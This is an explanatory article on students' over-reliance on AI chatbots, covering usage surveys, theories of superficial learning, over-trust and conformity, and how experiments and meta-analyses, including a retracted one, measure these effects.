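# Over-reliance on AI assistance in education: superficial learning, over-trust, loss of agency and intellectual conformity

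## What is over-reliance on AI, and what harms is it said to cause students?

Over-reliance on AI in education means depending on an AI system for schoolwork in a way that leads the student to a wrong answer or deprives them of the learning the work should have produced. People use the term for both failures, though they are rather different. The systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which can explain a concept, summarise a reading, draft an essay, or solve a problem and show the steps.

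A first-year student has ten probability problems due in the morning. The student photographs the sheet for a chatbot and copies out its ten worked solutions. In problem four, the student has to find the chance of drawing two red marbles from a bag of five red and five blue, without putting the first one back. The chance of red is 5/10 for the first marble and 4/9 for the second, because one red marble is gone. Multiplying the two gives 2/9, or about 22%.

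One form of over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer. Suppose the photograph comes out blurred and the chatbot solves the problem as if the first marble went back into the bag. It multiplies 5/10 by 5/10 and returns 25%. The working looks tidy, so the student hands it in and loses the mark. The student would have caught the mistake by spending half a minute comparing the solution with the wording of the problem.

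Now suppose the photograph is sharp and the chatbot returns the correct answer, 2/9. The student gets full marks. Three weeks later, the exam has the same problem with green and yellow counters, and the student cannot start it. Problem four was meant to make the student notice that the second fraction changes, and the student missed this by accepting the chatbot's answer instead of working it out.

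A more accurate chatbot would fix the first of these failures but not the second. It might even make the second worse, since a student who never catches the system in an error has less reason to look closely at the working. An accountant's job is to produce a correct figure, but a student's figure has almost no value in itself because the teacher already has it. The student benefits from working it out. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey report from the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, makes this point even about teenagers who take an answer from AI and then improve it, because the AI has arrived at the answer before they engage with the problem.

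### The vocabulary

Reliance, as a neutral term, is the use of an AI system's output or effort in place of one's own. For example, a physics student who mastered fractions years ago may sensibly rely on a chatbot for the arithmetic in a lab report. Cognitive offloading is the broader habit of passing mental work to any external aid, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI. In *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that offloading can help learning when it frees attention for harder thinking, but they also discuss its dangers. Homework outsourcing is the extreme case, in which the AI does most or all of the assignment.

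Assisted performance is how well a student does while the AI is available, which was ten out of ten in the example. Unassisted performance is how well the same student does later without it, and is the usual test of learning. Learning is superficial when assisted performance is high but unassisted performance is low, meaning the student finished the task well but gained no lasting knowledge or skill.

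Over-trust means believing or accepting AI output more than its accuracy warrants. Students who treat a system as right every time over-trust it, even if it is right 95 times in 100. Dependency is a settled habit of turning to AI that the student finds hard to give up. Being unable to begin any problem sheet without opening a chatbot might amount to dependency, though copying a single sheet does not. Learner agency is a student's ability to set goals, choose methods and judge results in their own learning.

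Intellectual conformity occurs when many students' ideas, wording or opinions converge on what the AI suggests. Unlike the other harms, it is visible only across a group of students. If two hundred students ask a chatbot for a thesis about *Hamlet* and most of them receive versions of the same idea, their essays will be more alike than if they had worked alone, even if each one is better.

### How many students use AI, and for what

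Almost every undergraduate in the United Kingdom now uses AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. It found that 95% used AI in at least one way, up from 66% in the 2024 edition, and 94% had used it to help with assessed work. The share who had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% to 8% to 12% over the three editions. Kortext, whose product summarises textbooks and quizzes students on them, sponsored the survey.

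American figures are lower, mostly because the questions are stricter. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57% of about 3,800 US college students were using AI in their coursework at least weekly in October 2025, and about one in five daily. Those students came from an opt-in online panel, which may not represent students in general. Among 13-to-17-year-olds, Common Sense Media found 70% using AI for schoolwork in a nationally representative survey of 1,017 teenagers in April and May 2026. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) describes a Pew Research survey of 1,458 teenagers in which 54% used AI for schoolwork, but only 10% used chatbots for most or all of it. Use is rising quickly. *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026) reports findings from the research organisation RAND that the share of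 students from middle school to college using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025.

How students use AI tools is more relevant to over-reliance than how many students have them. The three most detailed surveys asked different questions, so the columns below allow only a rough comparison.

| Use of AI | Stephenson and Armstrong: UK undergraduates, ever, for assessed work | Gallup: US college students who use AI, at least weekly | Common Sense Media: US teenagers who use AI for schoolwork |
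| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining difficult material | 61% | 64% | – |
| Summarising | 49% (articles) | 54% (lectures or notes) | – |
| Finding ideas | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Checking answers | – | 60% | 43% |
| Producing the work itself | 12% (AI text included directly) | 36% (writing papers) | 25% (answers used as they came) |

(Gallup's shares must describe AI users only, since 64% is more than the 57% of all students who use AI weekly for anything.)

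Explanation and checking come out well ahead of copying, but many students use AI both for answers and for other help. Common Sense Media found that among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 63% get answers from it in some form and 77% get help without direct answers. At least 40% must therefore do both, presumably depending on the subject and how late it is. In one of the better uses, described in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas has a chatbot write practice test questions and then answers them alone. This is close to the reverse of the marble case, because the student does the work on a problem the AI supplied.

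These figures are all self-reported, and students have reasons not to answer candidly. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, 332 incoming Dartmouth students and 1,003 students at other US colleges between June and September 2026. They asked about uses that probably help learning, such as generating quizzes and study guides, and uses that almost surely harm it, such as pasting in answers with little or no reflection. Students reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. Either they understate their own copying or they overestimate everyone else's, and a survey cannot show which. The true rate of copying could well be higher than the bottom row of the table suggests.

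Students have mixed opinions about how AI affects their own learning, often within the same survey. Two thirds of the teenage users in the Common Sense Media sample agreed that AI helps them understand their schoolwork rather than only speeding it up, while 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments. Of the British undergraduates, 49% thought AI had improved their student experience and 16% thought it had made it worse, including one who told Stephenson and Armstrong, "I'm not using my brain at all." In the RAND data that eSchool News reports, 67% of students said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking. These answers are good evidence that students worry, but they are poor evidence of whether AI harms or benefits learning, because a student who never worked through a problem can't know what doing so would have taught them.

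### A theory of how the harms connect

Favero and colleagues give the most explicit account of how the separate harms might be connected. Their February 2026 paper synthesizes earlier research and presents no new data. It groups the risks to students under cognition, agency, emotion and ethics.

They put offloading and the loss of effort under cognition. Their argument draws on an established idea in the psychology of learning, that some difficulty during study is desirable because the struggle makes knowledge last. Students tend to read the struggle as a sign that they are learning badly, and so prefer study that feels smooth. A chatbot that gives fluent answers at once reinforces that preference. Dependency, over-trust and intellectual conformity come under agency, as three ways in which students stop directing their own learning. The emotional risks include anxiety, guilt about using AI,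 and a loop in which unsure students use AI to avoid a challenge, lose confidence because they avoided it, and then use AI more. The ethical risks (surveillance, use of student data, cheating) concern institutions as much as students.

Favero and colleagues link these harms in "a reinforcing cycle". Offloading leaves students fewer occasions for effortful reasoning. As they make less effort, they come to feel they have learned when they have not, and to over-trust the AI. Over-trust weakens their agency, which leads to anxiety, lower confidence and dependency, and dependent students offload more.

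This account is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis. Each link is a separate causal claim that could be false even if the others are true. For example, a student can copy a chatbot's answers while expecting some of them to be wrong, which is offloading without over-trust. Someone who uses a chatbot only twice a year may trust it far too much but isn't dependent on it. The paper is also inconsistent about the order of events. In its discussion of agency, dependency often leads to over-trust, but in its cycle over-trust comes earlier and dependency comes at the end. Both may be true, since in a cycle each can lead to the other. But a model in which any factor can cause any other fits almost any finding, so each link has to be tested separately.

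The evidence for these links is also uneven. For the claim about conformity, Favero and colleagues cite a single paper, on generative AI in English-language education. The link from less effort to false confidence has more concrete support from a case study in Stephenson and Armstrong. Researchers gave medical students virtual patients to diagnose under four conditions: cases alone, cases with lecturers' feedback, cases with AI support, and cases with both. The students with AI but no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident, while those with both did best. The case study gives no scores or group sizes, and it cannot show that reduced effort caused the confidence. Still, the results match what the theory predicts, and the combined group's result suggests that the harm is not inherent in the tool.

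Favero and colleagues agree with that last point and do not want AI removed from schools. They expect it to harm students when it replaces their judgment and effort, and to help when it supports both. Much therefore depends on guardrails, which are design limits on an AI tutor, such as having it give hints instead of full answers.

### Experiments, and what 0.2 of a standard deviation means

Part of the evidence for the theory is correlational. Favero and colleagues cite research in which people who depended more on AI did worse on tests of critical thinking. AI may weaken critical thinking, but it could equally be that people who find such thinking hard go to AI for help, as the unsure student does in the emotional loop described above.

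A randomised experiment removes this ambiguity. Researchers randomly assign students to work with or without AI. With enough students, the two groups start out nearly equal in ability, motivation, sleep and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the AI group later does worse on a test that everyone takes without AI, the AI is the likely cause.

Researchers usually state the result as an effect size, the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. On an exam with an average of 65 marks and an SD of 15, an effect of 0.2 SD is three marks. In a class of thirty whose scores follow the usual bell curve, a student in the middle who gained or lost 0.2 SD would move up or down two or three places. If a teacher picked one student at random from each group of an experiment with that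 result, the student from the higher-scoring group would score higher about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

A teacher would not notice an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in one classroom, but across a whole school system it would add up to a good deal of learning. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs roughly 400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 40 in each group, the experiment would miss a real effect of that size about six times in seven, so a small trial that finds no difference does not rule out either harm or benefit.

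## How can harmful reliance be told apart from help that works?

Even an experiment with thousands of students can mislead if it compares only their homework marks. Researchers will nearly always find that AI helps, because the chatbot did some of the homework. They also have to measure how students perform without AI, and keep the two results separate.

### Two effects of the same tool

Suppose a school randomly assigns half its students to practise probability with a chatbot and the other half to practise without one. A week later, they all sit a test without AI. The scores in this example are invented.

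| | Practice | Test a week later, nobody has AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practised with AI | 80 | 50 |
| Practised without AI (control) | 50 | 60 |
| Difference | +30 | −10 |

The performance effect is the AI group's average score minus the control group's when the AI group can use its AI, here +30 points. The learning effect is the same difference when neither group has AI, here −10. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this test. Its central claim is that the performance effect does not determine the learning effect. A 30-point rise in practice scores therefore doesn't show whether a tool leaves students better or worse at working alone.

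The AI group's own fall, from 80 to 50, does not measure the harm. If those students had scored 65 on the test, they would still have fallen 15 points, but they would have beaten the control group by 5. Similarly, a short-sighted student reads the board badly without glasses, but that doesn't mean the glasses damaged the student's eyes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a framework for studying people who check claims with AI, uses the term "tool-removal cost" for the gap between working with the tool and working without it at the same moment. Trattner warns that this cost is neither a loss of skill nor a sign of dependence.

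A learning effect can be negative even when the AI students improved. If both groups would have scored 40 before they practised, the control group gained 20 points and the AI group gained 10. The AI group learned, but less than it would have by practising without AI.

### What makes the later test fair

Trattner asks for a delay before the test and for questions the students have not seen. An immediate test may measure what is still fresh in students' minds, and repeated questions may only measure their memory of the answers.

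Differences between groups can also change over time. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Some talked with an AI that argued against their particular misconception, some read a textbook correction, and some chatted with an AI about something neutral. Immediately afterwards, the corrective AI conversation had weakened the misconceptions more than either alternative. Two months later, both kinds of correction still showed a larger effect than the neutral chat. When a gap like this shrinks over time, the leading group may have forgotten or the other group may have caught up, so researchers need to report each group's scores at follow-up as well as the difference between them.

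The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Suppose the invented school had a third group, which spent the practice hour on something unrelated and scored 45 on the test. The students who practised with AI scored 5 points higher than this group, but 10 points lower than those who practised alone. The 10-point loss applies to a student who would otherwise have done the problems alone, and the 5-point gain to one who would have skipped them.

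The test also needs a rule about other aids. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) proposes allowing any aid that leaves the reasoning under assessment to the student. Reference books and calculators may be allowed, depending on the skill being tested.

Even a well-timed test can miss a specific harm if only the average score is reported, because better results on other questions can partly offset it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a study by Vicente and others in which 86 medical students practised diagnosis, some of them with a simulated AI that was right on most cases but consistently wrong on one difficult type. Working alone afterwards, the students who had used the AI got 26% of that type wrong, against 1% in the control group. They made slightly fewer errors than the control group on the other cases.

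### Better with the AI, worse without it

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) shows that scores earned with AI help can be a poor predictor of scores without it. The experiment recruited adults online to play the endgames of two board games. The more informative game was Othello, in which players flip each other's discs and whoever holds more of the 64 at the end wins. One group of 111 people played an endgame with a chat assistant they could consult, and a comparison group of 100 played it alone. Everyone then played two similar endgames without help. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move at every turn, so bad advice is unlikely to explain the results.

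The assisted players finished the first endgame with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those playing alone, a performance effect of nearly six discs. In the unassisted games, they led by a quarter of a disc, with a margin of error from about half a disc worse to one disc better, so any average learning effect was small.

Among the 97 assisted players who finished every round, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it. A teacher who ranked these players by their assisted game would therefore have tended to put the weaker unassisted players higher. The rank correlation was −0.307, where −1 means a complete reversal of order and 0 means no relationship between the two rankings.

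The conversations suggest why. Players who often asked for the next move did better in the assisted game and worse afterwards. Players who often explained their own thinking did no better in the assisted game but did better afterwards (a correlation of +0.36). One player opened with "where?!", then typed "now?" four times and finished in 68 seconds. That player won the assisted game by 33 discs to 31 but averaged only 24 when playing alone. Another player asked about principles, such as whether edge squares usually beat middle ones, and lost the assisted game badly with 19 discs. This player then averaged 36 alone, tied for the best unassisted score in the study, but complained that the assistant was not helpful.

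None of this proves that asking for answers did harm, because the players weren't assigned a way of talking to the assistant, and people who think aloud may simply pay more attention to the board. Li and colleagues tried to rule out differences in skill, but their only measures of it were one unaided move, the player's confidence in that move, and a self-rating. When they grouped players by how they talked to the assistant and compared them with the no-AI group, the only reliable difference was that players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.8 more discs per unassisted game. The players were also all adults whom the researchers had screened for writing good prompts. The unassisted games came straight after the assisted one, so the study is weak evidence of what anyone would remember a month later.

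### Which work can a student safely hand over?

In *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, a March 2026 report published by the University of Technology Sydney, Lodge and Loble try to predict which uses of AI will help and which will harm. They start from the limits of working memory, which can handle perhaps four new pieces of information at once. Some of the load on it, which they call intrinsic, comes from the material itself, such as the idea that the second fraction changes when the first marble drawn isn't put back. The rest is extraneous and comes from things like a confusing worksheet.

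In their account, offloading is beneficial when the AI takes over extraneous work and frees the student's attention for the intrinsic part, and detrimental when the AI takes over the intrinsic part. A student writing a history essay can concentrate on the evidence while the AI checks the grammar, but a student who asks for the whole essay skips the remembering, analysing and arguing that the essay was meant to practise. In mathematics, asking for a worked example or new practice problems counts as beneficial, while asking only for the answer counts as detrimental.

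Their best support for beneficial offloading is a 2025 study by Hong and others with 240 students. One group learned to use an AI for brainstorming and grammar but to do the analysis and evaluation themselves, and its critical thinking improved more than that of the control groups. The study lacked full random assignment, and it can't easily separate the effect of the offloading from the effect of being taught a sensible way to work.

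The distinction is useful, but it is harder to apply than the examples suggest. Lodge and Loble count brainstorming as a task a student can hand over, yet they also say that a student who outsources an essay loses the work of generating ideas. Grammar distracts the history student from the material, but a student learning English needs to practise it. Sorting a student's prompts into good and bad therefore requires knowing what the assignment was meant to teach. Even then, the result is only a prediction about the effect on learning, and a test taken without AI could prove it wrong.

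They are also inconsistent about what counts as such a test. They discount several studies that found benefits, arguing that a post-test or exam often measures short-term performance rather than durable learning. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which they treat as the most important evidence of harm. Students in that experiment took the exam minutes after practising.

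### Measuring over-trust

The two-effect test does not detect over-trust, which concerns what students do with an answer when they see it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concludes that neither trust ratings nor the accuracy of final decisions shows whether people relied on the AI when they should have. A student can distrust a chatbot and copy from it anyway, and a high score may only mean that the chatbot's answers were correct.

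Ten of those experiments used a pair of ratios from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The student first answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. The first answer is essential. If the student and the AI agreed from the start, the final answer cannot reveal whether the student relied on the AI, so the ratios leave those questions out. They use only two kinds of question:

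- Where the student was wrong and the AI was right, the first ratio is the share of questions on which the student switched to the right answer.
- Where the student was right and the AI was wrong, the second ratio is the share on which the student kept the right answer.

On an invented test of 100 questions, a student working alone would score 50 and the AI would score 80. On 40 questions the student is wrong and the AI is right, and the student switches to the AI's answer on 36 of them, a ratio of 0.9. On 10 questions the student is right and the AI is wrong, and the student keeps the right answer on only 3, a ratio of 0.3. On the remaining 50 they agree, and the student changes nothing. The student gains 36 right answers and loses 7, so the score rises from 50 to 79.

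The student clearly over-trusted the chatbot, giving up a correct answer 7 times out of 10 when the chatbot contradicted it, even though the result was very good in terms of accuracy. The final score was one mark lower than the student would have earned by copying every chatbot answer. A student who could always tell good advice from bad would have scored 90.

Neither ratio means much alone. Someone who accepts everything scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse. A person shows judgment by accepting a larger share of the right advice than of the wrong advice. The invented student accepts 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice.

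By that standard, the people in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment showed almost no judgment. The experiment predates today's chatbots. Participants decided whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a simple text classifier, and the researchers chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Participants who saw the advice without explanations switched to right advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. They therefore gave in to wrong advice 28% of the time, nearly as often as they accepted right advice, and seem mostly to have stuck to their first answer regardless of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. When the classifier also highlighted the words its advice was based on, people accepted right advice more often (39%) and resisted wrong advice about as often as before (69%).

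Explanations do not always work so well. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more willing to switch to right advice but less able to resist wrong advice. Recording only one of the ratios would have shown a clear benefit or a clear harm, depending on which was recorded. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), people overrode wrong AI advice in 40% of cases without explanations and 38% with them (a slightly different measure from Schemmer's). The overall score for appropriate reliance still rose by two to four percentage points with explanations, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. A pooled score can rise in this way when people follow advice more often and the AI is usually right.

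The ratios suit questions with one right answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that research on AI advice has mostly concerned systems that predict a single label, whereas a chatbot's essay outline can be sound in one paragraph and wrong in the next. The ratios are also hard to apply to homework, because many students consult the chatbot before they have an answer of their own. Making them answer first changes the behaviour under study, probably for the better. The ratios don't measure learning either, so the student who switched correctly 36 times may have learned nothing from doing so.

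### Measuring conformity and dependency

Teachers mark each essay on its own quality, so researchers have to compare essays with one another to measure conformity. For 200 essays on *Hamlet*, software can score all 19,900 pairs for similar wording or meaning and average the scores. Quality and similarity can rise together. With AI, for example, the average mark might rise from 60 to 68 while the share of essays with the same thesis rises from 20% to 60%.

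This measurement also needs a control group, since students who read the same play and heard the same lectures will write somewhat similar essays without any AI. Software that compares only wording can miss two students who used the same AI-generated thesis but paraphrased it thoroughly. Similarity is also not always harmful, because two hundred correct solutions to the marble problem should agree.

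Students are dependent on AI if they function badly without it, so judging dependency by how often they use it is a common mistake. Suppose two students use a chatbot every evening until the service fails the night before an essay is due. One writes the essay more slowly, while the other, who is dependent, cannot start, yet their usage records are identical. One in five US college students told Gallup that they use AI daily for coursework, and that group could include any mixture of these two kinds of student.

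To tell harmful reliance from help that works, a researcher has to take the AI away and see whether students start the work, how long they persist and how well they do, compared with similar students who did not use it. A drop in output after the AI is removed does not by itself show harm, just as a short-sighted student's trouble reading the board without glasses does not show that the glasses damaged their eyes.

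### What if AI is always available?

All of these tests depend on the assumption that it matters what a student can do without AI. A student might reasonably reply that AI will always be available, and that nobody tests accountants without their spreadsheets.

Philosophers have a stronger version of this argument. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that external resources can, under the right conditions, be part of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. On this view, testing what Otto knows without his notebook would be like testing someone else after removing part of their brain. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite this tradition as a reason not to treat unaided performance as the only legitimate benchmark.

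Research on calculators seems to support the student as well. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average students could improve them. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained use appeared to hold back basic skills. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels* (Ellington, 2003) combined 54 studies and found that skills improved when both lessons and tests included calculators. When the tests excluded them, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered learning.

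This evidence is reassuring about calculators, and it came from the kind of test the student wants to abolish. It doesn't apply well to chatbots, because a calculator leaves more of the work to its user. In the marble problem, the student must work out that the second fraction is 4/9 before using a calculator to multiply it by 5/10, whereas a chatbot does both steps. Lodge and Loble draw the same contrast, describing AI as a partner that can summarise, analyse and create.

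Otto's notebook is a poor match for a different reason. Otto believes its entries without a second thought, but he wrote them himself and had already accepted each one as true. A student who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic has never considered the answer before, so believing it without a second thought is over-trust unless the chatbot is nearly always right.

One reply to the student is that someone has to check the answers, and Lodge and Loble argue that spotting errors in AI output depends almost entirely on what the user already knows. This reply gets weaker as AI gets more accurate, since a person who checks a thousand answers to find one mistake may reasonably stop checking. But it still applies because, as Shintani notes, a correct calculation can answer a question other than the one the person meant to ask. With the blurred photograph, 25% was the right answer, but to a problem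 in which the marble is put back. A more capable chatbot might still misread such a photograph, and only someone who understood why replacing the marble matters would notice.

The other reply is that later learning builds on earlier learning, and I find no easy way round it.

This holds even if the AI never makes a mistake. A student who knows fractions well sees 4/9 at a glance and has attention left for the new idea, while one who doesn't must handle the counting, the fraction and the new idea at once, in a working memory with room for about four things. An AI can explain the next topic patiently, but the student still has to follow the explanation with that same working memory.

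The student could answer that there is no need to learn the next topic either, since the AI will handle that as well. This is consistent, but it is now an argument against studying the subject at all, and its strength depends on the subject. Hardly anyone regrets that schools stopped teaching square roots by hand, but few parents would want schools to stop teaching reading. If a skill is dispensable, the later test can allow the tool that replaces it. A physics exam can allow calculators because it isn't testing arithmetic, whereas a multiplication test for nine-year-olds is.

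## What do the research reviews conclude, and how far can they be trusted?

Few teachers or officials have time to read experiments one by one, so they mostly rely on reviews, which gather the studies on a question and summarize their combined findings. There are many of these reviews. Stanford University's SCALE initiative keeps a public list of research on AI in education, the *Research Study Repository*, which held 1,278 studies in April 2026. By November, its *Systematic Review* page had 135 entries.

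The reviews appear to contradict each other. Some warn that AI weakens students' thinking and makes them dependent on it, while others report gains large enough to lift a student from the middle of a class of thirty to about sixth place. Most of the warnings come from systematic or scoping reviews, which sort findings into themes and describe them. The large gains come from meta-analyses, which convert each study's result into an effect size and average the results, giving more weight to more precise studies.

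### Reviews that report harm

An early review of over-reliance on chatbots, from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, as decent evidence of what people feared in ChatGPT's first year. It concluded from 14 papers that dependence on AI can weaken critical thinking, analytical thinking and decision-making. The reviewers had searched for terms such as "misleading information", "biases" and "plagiarism", so they were likely to find papers about problems. The papers included a study of 16 college students, another of 15 people learning English, and a survey of 245 Indonesian undergraduates in which 75% saw a risk to critical thinking. Several others were arguments about ChatGPT that didn't study any students. The review also seems to count one study twice, since it credits a survey of 327 academics in the Philippines to two papers.

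*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviews 70 empirical studies from computer science, education and psychology. It links faults in the AI, such as invented facts and bias, to effects on students, including over-reliance, weaker independent learning and loss of agency.

Not all of the review's 70 studies tested whether AI harms learning. The reviewers say the computer scientists mostly examined the systems, while the education researchers and psychologists examined the learners. Delikoura and colleagues connected the two with a model they built from the combined literature. A study showing that chatbots invent facts supports only the first part of that model, because an invented fact misleads a student only if the student believes it. The reviewers also asked how people use AI in education, how researchers measure its impact, what risks arise,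 and what might reduce them. Their questions did not cover how often harm occurs or how it compares with the benefits.

A scoping review by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education*, is more balanced. They searched one database, Web of Science, in March 2026 for peer-reviewed articles in English about generative AI and university students. They say AI can strengthen learner agency when students plan, check and revise, and erode it when students hand over their thinking and accept the AI's output. They also used this distinction to sort the studies, so the studies were likely to fit it. They have left the number of articles found and rejected for a later version of their preprint.

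Their conclusion rests on 30 core studies. Their table labels six of these as experiments and four as interventions or comparisons between groups. Three are conceptual papers, and the other 17 are mostly surveys, interviews and correlational studies. In one of the surveys, more frequent users of AI reported both more confidence and more dependence on it, but a survey can't show which caused which. Most of the experiments appear to compare one way of providing AI with another, such as guided use with direct answers, so they can show which design works better but not what the students would have learned without AI.

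The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, went further in its January 2026 report, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, concluding that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently overshadow the benefits. The researchers reviewed more than 400 studies and held interviews and focus groups across 50 countries. They called the project a premortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. This is a sensible way to spot dangers early, but people who set out to imagine failures will usually find some, and the exercise doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

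### Large gains, and a retraction

Meta-analyses report much more positive results. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning* (Yeo and Lansford, 2025) drew on 228 studies and reported an effect on cognition of r = 0.53. That is equivalent to a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, or 19 marks on an exam with a standard deviation of 15. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) found a moderate positive effect across 22 publications. Such results soon reach teachers. For example, *Artificial Intelligence*, an evidence summary from Australian Catholic University, relies on five meta-analyses that it describes as high-quality, including one with "very large effects".

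The best-known of these papers has been retracted. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD, or 13 marks on the same exam. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), readers accessed the paper almost 400,000 times within a month, partly because influential people shared it as proof that AI belongs in schools.

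Critics objected almost at once. Ben Williamson, a researcher in digital education at the University of Edinburgh, pointed out to 404 Media that ChatGPT was only two and a half years old. That left little time for dozens of teams to design, run and write up good studies and get them through peer review, and for Wang and Fan to then combine the results. Another researcher, Ilkka Tuomi, noticed that Wang and Fan had copied the search terms of an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and others, including its spelling mistakes. Tuomi also found that some of the 51 studies came from low-quality and possibly predatory journals, which will publish almost anything for a fee.

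The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. Its *Retraction Note* (2026) cites discrepancies in the analysis, first raised by Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, that undermined the editor's confidence in the conclusions. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's correspondence. The note does not describe the discrepancies, so the retraction shows that the result was unreliable but not what the correct result would have been.

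Some of the problems were easy to see in the underlying studies. In *Color Me Confounded*, a critique in *Computers & Education*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) found that 31 of the 51 articles were already in the meta-analysis by Deng and others. They had to discard four of the other 20 because one was a duplicate, one had itself been retracted, one did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and one was a meta-analysis.

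### Did the tool or the teaching cause the gain?

Lawson and colleagues focused mainly on a problem that would remain even if every article belonged. Suppose one class practises probability with ChatGPT, which comments on each answer, while another class does the same problems without feedback. If the ChatGPT class does better on a later test, the chatbot may be the reason. But feedback helps students learn whatever its source, so an answer key with worked steps might have helped as much. The comparison is confounded, meaning that the tool and the teaching method changed together and the experiment can't separate their effects.

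Lawson and colleagues examined the studies in both meta-analyses to find out how common this was. They checked whether the ChatGPT and control groups had the same general teaching method, the same amount of practice with the kind of task on the final test, and the same amount of time. They judged the method fairly leniently, counting any kind of feedback in both groups as a match even if ChatGPT was more personal or responsive.

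The meta-analysis by Deng and others, which is still in print, reported an average gain of 0.70 SD. It supplied 63 comparisons between a ChatGPT group and a control group. The teaching methods matched in 11 of these and differed in 19, and the difference in teaching favoured the ChatGPT group in 18 of the 19. The articles gave too little detail to tell whether the methods matched in the other 33. Only six comparisons clearly passed all three checks.

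In seven comparisons the students could still use ChatGPT during the final test, so the results measure how well they performed with help rather than how much they learned. In one study's translation test, the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT while the control group worked by hand.

After Lawson and colleagues removed these and the studies that relied on students' own impressions, 41 comparisons were left. Students who used ChatGPT did better than the control group in 27 and worse in two, and most of the rest found no significant difference. Of the 29 in which one group clearly did better, only two had groups that were shown to be comparable. The ChatGPT group did better in one of those and worse in the other.

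Many of the studies that didn't pass all three checks left out information needed to judge them. If every unclear case is counted as a pass, the number that pass all three rises from six to 43 out of 63. Lawson and colleagues therefore showed that most of these studies can't establish what caused the gain, but not that there was no gain.

The confounded studies can still inform some decisions. If a chatbot is the only realistic way to give 900 students feedback every evening, a head teacher may not care whether the chatbot or the feedback caused the improvement. For that decision, it makes sense to test the two together, but the comparison has to be with what the school would otherwise do. Nearly a third of the 63 comparisons described the control group only with a label such as "lecture method".

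### How researchers detect and correct publication bias

Even perfectly designed studies can give a misleading average if some of them are never published. This problem, called publication bias, arises because researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, meaning results larger than chance alone would usually produce, so a team that finds no difference may never write up its study.

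If journals publish only significant gains, the small studies they publish will tend to exaggerate the effect more than the large ones. Suppose AI really improves test scores by 0.2 SD, and hundreds of teams test it, some with 40 students in each group and some with 400. Chance will push each result above or below 0.2, and will push the results of the small studies much further.

| | 40 students per group | 400 students per group |
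| --- | --- | --- |
| True effect | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Smallest gain that counts as significant | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Average of the published studies | 0.55 | 0.22 |

A small study can't get published unless it overestimates the effect at least twofold, and the published ones overestimate it almost threefold on average, even though nobody has cheated. The large studies estimate the effect almost correctly because most of them reach significance without needing a chance overestimate.

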